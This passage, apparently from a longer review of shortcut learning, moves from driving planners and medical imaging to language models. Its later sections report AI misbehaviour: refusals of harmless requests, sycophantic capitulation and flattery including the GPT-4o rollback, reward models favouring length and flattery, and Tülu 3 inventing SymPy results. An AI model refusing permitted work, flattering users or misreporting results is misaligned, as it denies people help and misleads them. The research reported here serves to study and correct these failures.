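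Planners over-follow a target point and ignore a command, as one would expect from training on recorded driving. The point's coordinates reveal a lot about the path the driver took, but the word "left" adds little if the car is already slowing down in a left-turn lane.

A steady score is also ambiguous, since the planner may be ignoring the command or driving where the command makes no difference. *PlanContext* (2026) separates these cases by changing the command while keeping the camera images the same. In some scenes, the car can take the new turn immediately. In others it can't, because the turn is too far ahead, the road has no such turn, or the car has already committed to another route. A planner that ignores commands will fail where the turn is available, and one that always obeys them will fail in the other scenes.

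The car's own speed is another cue. A car that is braking will probably keep braking, so its present motion predicts its path over the next few seconds. An early benchmark, nuScenes, compared planned paths with the path a human driver had taken. Planners without cameras scored surprisingly well on it using only the car's motion and the navigation command. A later benchmark, NAVSIM, excluded scenes in which keeping the same velocity was good enough, and scored safety and progress instead of similarity to the human driver's path.

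Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested whether NAVSIM requires a planner to see the traffic. They replaced a leading planner's camera images with stored information from earlier drives past the same place. This information could show the layout of the road and how busy it usually was, but not the cars and pedestrians there now.

| What the planner used | NAVSIM score |
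|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 20.7 |
| Own motion and command, simple network | 66.4 |
| Own motion and command, leading planner | 72.9 |
| Own motion, command and memories of the place | 91.1 |
| Own motion, command and current camera images | 93.7 |

Human drivers scored 94.8. The planner without current images drove more cautiously and lost points mainly for making less progress. The researchers examined cases where it stopped at a red light or a crosswalk, and in most of them the car was already braking when the test began. Each test covered only four seconds, so the planner only had to keep braking.

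These results show that a planner can score high on NAVSIM without current images, which undermines the use of that score as evidence that a planner reacts to traffic. They do not show that planners with cameras ignore the traffic, since the researchers had retrained this planner to work without current images. The planner's score fell considerably more on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, two benchmarks in which it has to keep responding as the scene changes.

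Developers can also try to block the cue. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) argues that common designs give the planning stage unrestricted access to data on the car's motion, and it introduces a planner with a separate branch that must plan from the scene without that data.

### Tokens, ink and beer

Medical images contain traces of how, where and why someone took them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia and about 1% from the other, so the hospital was a strong cue for pneumonia. Hospitals leave visible marks on X-rays, such as the metal tokens technicians use to label left and right, and a network trained to identify the hospital was right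 more than 99.9% of the time.

The researchers measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospital systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking the images in the first set by hospital alone would have scored 0.861.

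The drop in performance at the third hospital could have had other causes, such as different patients or equipment. A further experiment is more persuasive. The researchers selected training images so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, and the network then did better on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from the third.

Skin cancer allows a cleaner test, because researchers can photograph the same mole with and without the cue. Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with violet ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested a commercially available network on 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance…*, 2019). The network wrongly flagged 17 of the harmless moles when they were unmarked and 58 when they were marked with ink. Cropping out the ink reduced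 the false alarms to 3.

Like the brake light, the ink is a consequence of the decision the network is supposed to make. A doctor has already judged the mole suspicious, and the network picks up on that judgement. Rulers are a more famous example. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, and Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) reported in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that their network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. The ink study is better evidence because it compared the same lesions with and without ink.

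In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, a deliberately absurd task. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Knee anatomy presumably doesn't show what people eat or drink, but X-rays also contain information about the clinic, the machine and the patient's background, all of which can correlate with diet. If the task had been medically plausible, researchers might have mistaken the same scores for a discovery.

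Removing a known mark like a token or an ink line may therefore not be enough, because the remaining cues can be spread across the image. Cues also don't have to be objects. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions dementia models that relied on image quality, and a model in a sheet-metal factory that predicted product quality from production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal.

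### What an incident report can establish

The medical researchers could change the ink or the mix of hospitals and observe the effect, but investigators of a road incident usually have one event and whatever the car recorded.

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents. In some, drivers alleged that the car had crossed double-yellow lines or entered an opposing lane. In others, it allegedly went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane marked for through traffic. NHTSA had not yet made findings about these allegations.

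Even if every allegation is true, several explanations are possible. The car may not have detected the marking, or it may have detected it and given priority to something else. Its map may have been wrong. It may also have followed some cue that usually indicates the correct lane, such as the path of other cars. That December, NHTSA asked Tesla for the evidence needed to distinguish some of these explanations (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). For each crash, it asked what markings the system had perceived, whether it had done so correctly, whether the markings conflicted with the map, and which lane the system had planned to enter.

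Repeated incidents in one place are more informative because they make a random fault less likely and give investigators somewhere to run tests. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Huang's car had steered towards the same gore before. But repetition does not identify which feature of the place is responsible. Incident reports also omit the times a car behaved correctly when a cue and the intended target conflicted, so they are not enough to estimate how often a system follows the cue.

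One kind of error can have several causes. Zoox, a robotaxi company, identified 62 occasions in 2025 when its cars had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists causes that include cars misidentifying double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. None of these is an obvious case of following a cue instead of the goal it marks.

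In May 2026, seven Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. Its software update addressed both possible causes, so even if the cars now stay out of closed lanes, that will not show whether the original error was in their priorities, their perception or both.

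## Which words and phrasings do language models respond to instead of the request?

Researchers can test whether a language model responds to a particular word by changing that word and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Much of the early evidence came from *natural language inference*, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether the premise means the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

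### Words that gave away the answer

To build large datasets for this task, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The workers found quick ways to do this, such as adding a negation to write a contradiction. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". As a result, "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction.

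Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It could not do the task as intended because it never saw a premise, but it still got 67% right on the SNLI dataset and about 53% on MultiNLI. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

DIIN, a leading model that was given the premises too, scored 93.4% on the SNLI questions that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that DIIN used many of the same cues as the classifier, though the remaining questions may also have been harder for other reasons. A model that used only those cues would have got nearly all of the remaining questions wrong, so DIIN also used the premises.

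Deleting examples that contain a cue doesn't solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of a different answer. Adding examples in which the cue appears with a different answer is more promising, because the original data has so few. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports only 1,521 entailments with a negation word among 206,175 MultiNLI training examples.

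Some cues involve the whole sentence. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right just by noticing that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. That rule fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule was right in about 89% of these examples. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contained a negation, so a model could get those right by relying on the negation and still use overlap elsewhere.

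McCoy and colleagues then wrote test sentences on which the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it fail. After training on MultiNLI, four models scored under 10% on most of these sentences, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, then a state-of-the-art model, scored 0% on sentences that swapped the subject and object. Earlier tests had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably didn't fail for lack of ability. Adding similar sentences to the training data reduced the errors.

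Some programs that detect abusive comments learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

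The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the data for the worst-affected words. This reduced the bias without making the classifier noticeably worse on ordinary comments, while adding 4,620 random passages did not help. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that a later version of the Perspective API toxicity classifier had less of this bias but still had some. *SLAyiNG* (2025) found the same problem in two other classifiers, which flagged 7.81% and 31.16% of harmless examples of queer slang as toxic.

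### Sentence patterns as a sign of the topic

Large language models can also pick up cues from grammar. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied *syntactic templates* in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). These are recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb-verb-noun-verb. If geography questions usually have one template and food questions another, a model could use the template to guess what kind of answer to give.

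The researchers built a training set of 21,606 facts in which each type of fact had its own template. For example, every fact about which country something belongs to used a sentence like "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". They trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on these sentences. They then tested the models on the same facts, using either the usual template or one from another topic, and varied the wording in several ways. These are the accuracies of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters:

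| Wording of the prompt | Based on the usual template | Based on another topic's template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by about half when the researchers separated the template from its topic. Replacing key words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", made almost no difference if the question kept its usual template. These results suggest that the model relied more on the sentence's form than on its meaning.

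However, random words with the same parts of speech reduced accuracy to 0.13, so the model was not using the grammatical pattern alone. The experiment also made the template unusually important. The researchers kept the wording vague to avoid revealing the topic, so the template was often the best clue to the intended fact. Some of the errors may therefore have been reasonable answers to an ambiguous prompt.

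Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. For each question, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar if not. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. Sorting the templates this way makes some gap likely even without a topic cue, because a template that failed once will often fail again after small changes in wording.

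The researchers call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They also did not test reasoning models. They found that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request, so these cues may matter for safety as well as accuracy.

### Refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make them refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of a model that would not explain how to blow up a balloon. They suspected that the cause was the form of the refusals in the training data, most of which began with a standard apology, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gave a reason.

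To test this, they trained the same models on different versions of 256 safety examples, mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmless but risky-sounding requests answered | Harmful requests answered, on two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Apology only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
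| Reason naming the specific request | 80% | 4% and 5% |

The requests were the same in every version, so the form of the response made the difference. This is probably because a standard apology is the same whatever the user asked, so the model can learn to produce it in response to a single word such as "bomb". The model has to use more of the request to explain why counterfeiting money is illegal. However, dropping the apology slightly increased how often the model answered harmful requests on one of the tests.

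Harmless-sounding words can trigger a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the harmless wording left after the explicitly harmful words are removed from a training request. In "Research ways to make counterfeit money", for instance, that might be "Research ways to make". In the models' internal representations, harmless requests that were refused were closer to this leftover wording than those that were answered. This correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the wording.

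In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and added one unrelated word to the end of each, such as a slur or a violent or sexual term. The refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points more than it did with neutral words. But in 98.6% of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have misread what the user wanted rather than ignored it.

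### Accidental triggers

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through *post-training*, which combines many separate datasets. One might teach the model to write code, another to refuse harmful requests and a third to correct false claims. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining these chunks of data creates accidental triggers. Each dataset demonstrates a behaviour but rarely shows when the behaviour is inappropriate. If the prompts in a dataset share some incidental feature, the model can learn to produce the behaviour whenever that feature appears.

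Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, sometimes answers formally worded questions about language by writing code. In its combined training data, formal vocabulary is much more common in coding prompts than elsewhere. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of these appearances are in one coding dataset. The problem is visible only in the combined data. A developer who checked the coding dataset on its own would see nothing wrong, because code is the right answer to the prompts in it.

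The triggers can be very specific. Tülu 3's training data contained several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the model learned to refuse a range of ordinary questions about that phone.

### Searching for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find these failures without access to a model's training data or internal workings. It uses a list of *attributes*, which are short descriptions of a prompt such as "The query is in Russian" or "The query is about cars". Each search looks for one kind of failure, for instance contradicting a user who is right, and repeats these steps:

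1. SURF picks up to five attributes, at random in the first round.
2. A language model writes a prompt that has all of them.
3. The model under test answers the prompt.
4. Another language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 against a written description of the failure, called a rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
5. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it. It is then more likely to pick attributes with higher weights.

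Suppose the kept prompts score 90, 80 and 60. If the first two contain a yes-or-no question, that attribute gets a weight of 170. If only the third is about cars, that attribute gets a weight of 60. SURF will then pick yes-or-no questions almost three times as often as cars.

The researchers searched for five kinds of failure in Tülu 3 and in several leading commercial models of the time. They kept the 75 top prompts from each search and reported how many of the answers broke the rubric:

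| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a user who is right | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
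| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

These figures come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that SURF found 75 harmless prompts that the model refused. With typical settings, a search generates between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts and keeps the ones that produce the worst answers. A low figure could mean that a model rarely fails in that way or that SURF was bad at finding the failures. The attributes came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which may have made the search more effective on Tülu 3 than on the other models.

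The failures were repeatable. The researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. For most kinds of failure, the model failed tens of percent of the time, and rewording the prompt made little difference. Failures were much rarer when the researchers added the system prompts (standing instructions) that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, so the figures in the table apply to models without such instructions.

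### "Is 5+8=13?"

When a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replies that this is incorrect and then gives the very same sum as the correct answer. The model has the sum right, so it isn't failing at arithmetic. Murray and colleagues asked it about another sum in dozens of ways, 20 times each:

| Prompt | Answers of "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
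| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Can 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |

The phrasing matters, but the researchers could not find a rule that explained which phrasings caused the error. They suspect the model learned to contradict users from data meant to teach it to correct false claims.

In another case, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a function called `purchaseVoucher` that worked like an existing function for listing invoices. Sonnet refused and called the request "extremely dangerous and likely illegal". Murray and colleagues attribute this to financial words such as "voucher" and "invoice". Their explanation is plausible, but they did not report testing it by renaming the functions, and they could not search Anthropic's training data for the cause.

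The other models made similar mistakes. GPT-5.1 turned a list of suggestions such as "If it's sunny, go for a walk" into a Python program. Grok 4.1 refused an ordinary request for a timetable. When a man with severe cancer asked whether to pay for treatment, Gemini 3 weighed his survival against his family's debts. He had asked for an analysis of principles, so Gemini was following part of the request, but it ignored his distress.

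### Tracing a trigger to its source

Ai2 released all of Tülu 3's training data, so researchers can search it for the cause of a failure. Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, for this search. A language model first writes ten descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training response. TURF then groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.

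When Tülu 3 wrote unneeded code, the likely trigger was highly formal vocabulary in the user's prompt. TURF finds such triggers using the training data. One language model describes the bad answer without knowing what is wrong with it, and another picks out the descriptions most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples". TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses and counts how many of their prompts share each feature of the user's prompt. The feature with the highest count is the likely trigger. In the Tülu 3 case, 831 of the 1,000 prompts had highly formal vocabulary.

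A feature can also have a high count because it is common throughout the training data, so TURF provides only a hypothesis, which researchers can test by adding the suspected trigger to a prompt. About 23% of the prompts in one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other mathematics datasets. In that dataset, 65% of the responses used SymPy, a Python library. When the researchers added LaTeX formatting to other mathematics problems without changing their content, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often. It couldn't run the library, so it made up the results and got more answers wrong.

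In a similar experiment, researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for brief answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a comparison model, Qwen2-7B, changed very little. This makes it less likely that the new format was simply harder to understand.

The training data for the language model Tülu 3 includes about 11,000 prompts that teach it to challenge the user. Around 250 of them ask about false inventions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the correct response is that he didn't. Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. In those 250 examples, every question of this form contained a false claim, so they didn't teach the model to check whether the claim was true.

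Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of true and false examples. Removing false-invention questions or adding true ones made the models less likely to reject true claims. Removing the rest of the 11,000 prompts also reduced these errors, which suggests that the datasets had reinforced each other. Even without those prompts, the models still rejected over 90% of false claims, so developers may be able to train models that accept true claims and still correct false ones.

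The researchers ran another such experiment on a harmless habit. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", as do more than 100,000 of its training examples. Models that never saw the phrase in this training data never used it. The more examples without the phrase the researchers included, the less often the models used it.

These experiments show that training examples can create accidental triggers, but they covered only the stage in which a model imitates example responses. Tülu 3 then went through further training on preferences and on problems with checkable answers. The tracked behaviours became stronger in some cases and weaker in others, but generally did not disappear. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* applies a related idea to preference training. The company reports that it can predict before training which behaviours a preference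 dataset will strengthen or weaken, and trace them to the responsible examples.

Murray and colleagues also compared Tülu 3 models of 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same example responses. They measured three habits, including giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian and leaving out any introduction after the words "Write a Python function". All three models had clearly learned the habits, so greater size alone did not prevent them. The smallest model showed them most consistently, but the strength of a habit did not change regularly with size, and three habits are too few to establish a trend.

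### Talking longer for a better mark

People have a reason to find out which cues an automatic exam marker uses. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to trick an automatic essay marker. The most successful essay repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. It got the highest possible score from the program and the lowest from a human reader.

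Gao and colleagues studied systems that mark learners' spoken English. A longer answer is often a sign of fluency, so examiners' marks also tend to rise with length. The researchers therefore asked whether the automatic marks were more closely related to length than the examiners' marks were. They used *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two measures put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

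| Marker | Correlation with examiners' marks | With number of words | With speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examiners | | 0.659 | 0.450 |
| Model that reads a transcript | 0.758 | 0.872 | |
| Model that hears the audio | 0.612 | 0.780 | 0.705 |
| General language model, not trained for marking | 0.755 | 0.733 | |

The higher correlations are weaker evidence than they seem for Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the two trained models rely too much on length. Examiners' marks vary for reasons that no model can predict. This variation weakens their correlation with length, but it is absent from a model's marks. For an ideal predictor that minimises squared error, the expected correlation with word count is the examiners' correlation with word count divided by the model's correlation with the examiners. For the transcript model, that is 0.659 ÷ 0.758, or 0.87, almost exactly what the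 researchers measured. The formula applies to ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide to rank correlations.

The general language model agreed with the examiners about as well, and its marks correlated less with word count, so a marker can be equally accurate while depending less on length. The study did not test whether a candidate could get a better mark by rambling. One way to test this would be to repeat part of an answer and see whether its mark goes up.

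To reduce the reliance on length, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = −(correlation with examiners' marks) + λ × (correlation with word count)

A larger λ makes the penalty stronger. At a λ of about 0.13, the transcript model's marks were no more closely related to word count than the examiners' marks were, and its accuracy remained competitive. Stronger penalties reduced its accuracy more sharply. The method does not require access to the model's internals, but developers have to know which cue to penalise and be able to measure it.

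## What do reward models mistake for quality?

The systems that automatically marked spoken English tended to give longer answers higher marks. Reward models can have the same fault, and it matters more in their case because developers use their scores to train language models.

### From preferences to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

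P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 0.5 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 62%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is the same as in the earlier logistic regression example, except that the margin is now the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A reward model can therefore come to rely on an available cue in the same way.

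Developers then train the language model to maximise this quantity:

average score − β × drift from the starting model

The drift is a measure called KL divergence, which grows as the model's answers become less like those it gave before. The penalty is there to stop the model from chasing high scores with strange or repetitive text. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that strikes the best balance:

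new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose a reward model measures quality correctly but adds a bonus of 0.5 for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words):

| | Quality | Length | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 100 tokens | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Answer B | 1.5 | 300 tokens | 1.5 | 3.0 |

If people's choices depend only on quality, they prefer A 62% of the time, but the reward model predicts that they will prefer B 62% of the time. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the trained model writes B 99% of the time. Raising β to 1 strengthens the penalty and reduces this to 62%, but the model still favours the worse answer. The stronger penalty would also limit the model's improvement if the scores were right.

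### Longer answers

In the first version of *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of training with a reward model came from longer answers. They used three sets of preferences: people's judgements of answers to general questions, upvote rankings of answers to technical questions, and artificially generated preferences between dialogues.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
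|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the rise in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The researchers separated the effect of length from other changes by grouping answers into 20-token length bands and measuring how much the score rose within each band. The 2% figure is shaky because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. A stronger drift penalty left more overlap in length. With that penalty, the share of the gain that occurred within bands was 15% for general questions, so most of the gain still came from longer answers.

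In the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a set length. The resulting models won about as often as those trained on the learned reward. Language models simulating human judges decided the winners, and they may favour long answers. Such a bias couldn't fully explain the result, though, because on the general questions, models trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty steered the length-only models away from padding and towards more descriptive answers.

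Length only weakly predicted the training preferences, as always choosing the longer answer was right just 56% to 63% of the time. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason by tracking each training pair. The models kept giving similar scores to both answers in most pairs. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most of the pairs the models ranked wrongly by a wide margin. A small number of pairs that were easy to learn from length may have had an outsized influence on the models.

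The researchers also removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. For technical questions, this eliminated the correlation with length but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 62%. For general questions, the reward model was barely better than guessing, and for dialogue, the correlation hardly changed.

### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward can't show which of the two a reward model responds to. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness.

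For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add more of it, for example by turning a sentence about exercise into a numbered list. The model then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They made 100 pairs per feature, asked three people to judge each pair and took the majority view.

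Four reward models trained on the same public data disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs of answers. Choosing at random would give 50% disagreement, and the models did worse than that on jargon and vagueness. They disagreed with people least on lists. The models preferred the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked lists about as much. A list can be part of the goal or only a cue for it, depending on what readers want from the answer.

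The reward models also chose the flattering answer about as often as people did. But the researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges too, and these general-purpose models chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human judges with a language model may therefore add a bias that the human judgements didn't have.

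The training data may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models' preferences were stronger than these modest leanings. On the rewritten pairs, which isolated each feature, people slightly disliked having more of it (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model favoured it (+0.36).

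Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Changing the training data can therefore change the models' preferences, although this does not prove that the imbalances in the original data caused those preferences. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had not originally favoured those two features more than people did.

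The tests covered only single questions in English. But later reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found biases in five high-quality reward models towards length, flattery, overconfidence, particular models' writing styles and answers in a certain position.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants studied. When a user replied to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

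To find out whether human preferences encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a simple statistical model to predict from these features which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

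The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with answers that agreed or disagreed with the user. It scored the sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the sycophantic answers were the most convincing of 4,096 attempts while the corrections gave no explanation. When the corrections explained the user's mistake, the reward model usually scored them higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

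Some kinds of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that training began. Two kinds decreased when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. Human preferences are therefore one plausible source of sycophancy among several.

Agreement is also often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account by labelling whether each user's claim was valid. For three sets of human preferences, they calculated how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable:

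| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

These results weaken the claim that people simply reward flattery. In two of the three datasets, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right about the facts than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the preference was stronger when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

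If most users in a dataset are right, agreeing with them predicts a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model could then learn to associate agreement with reward in general, even when the user is wrong. The false-invention questions in Tülu 3's training data had the reverse effect, because every correct response to them contradicted the user.

Developers increasingly use a language model with written grading criteria to provide the reward, and this can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automatic judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained one small model with criteria that emphasised these values and another with criteria that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the second.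 The effect is small, especially as the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

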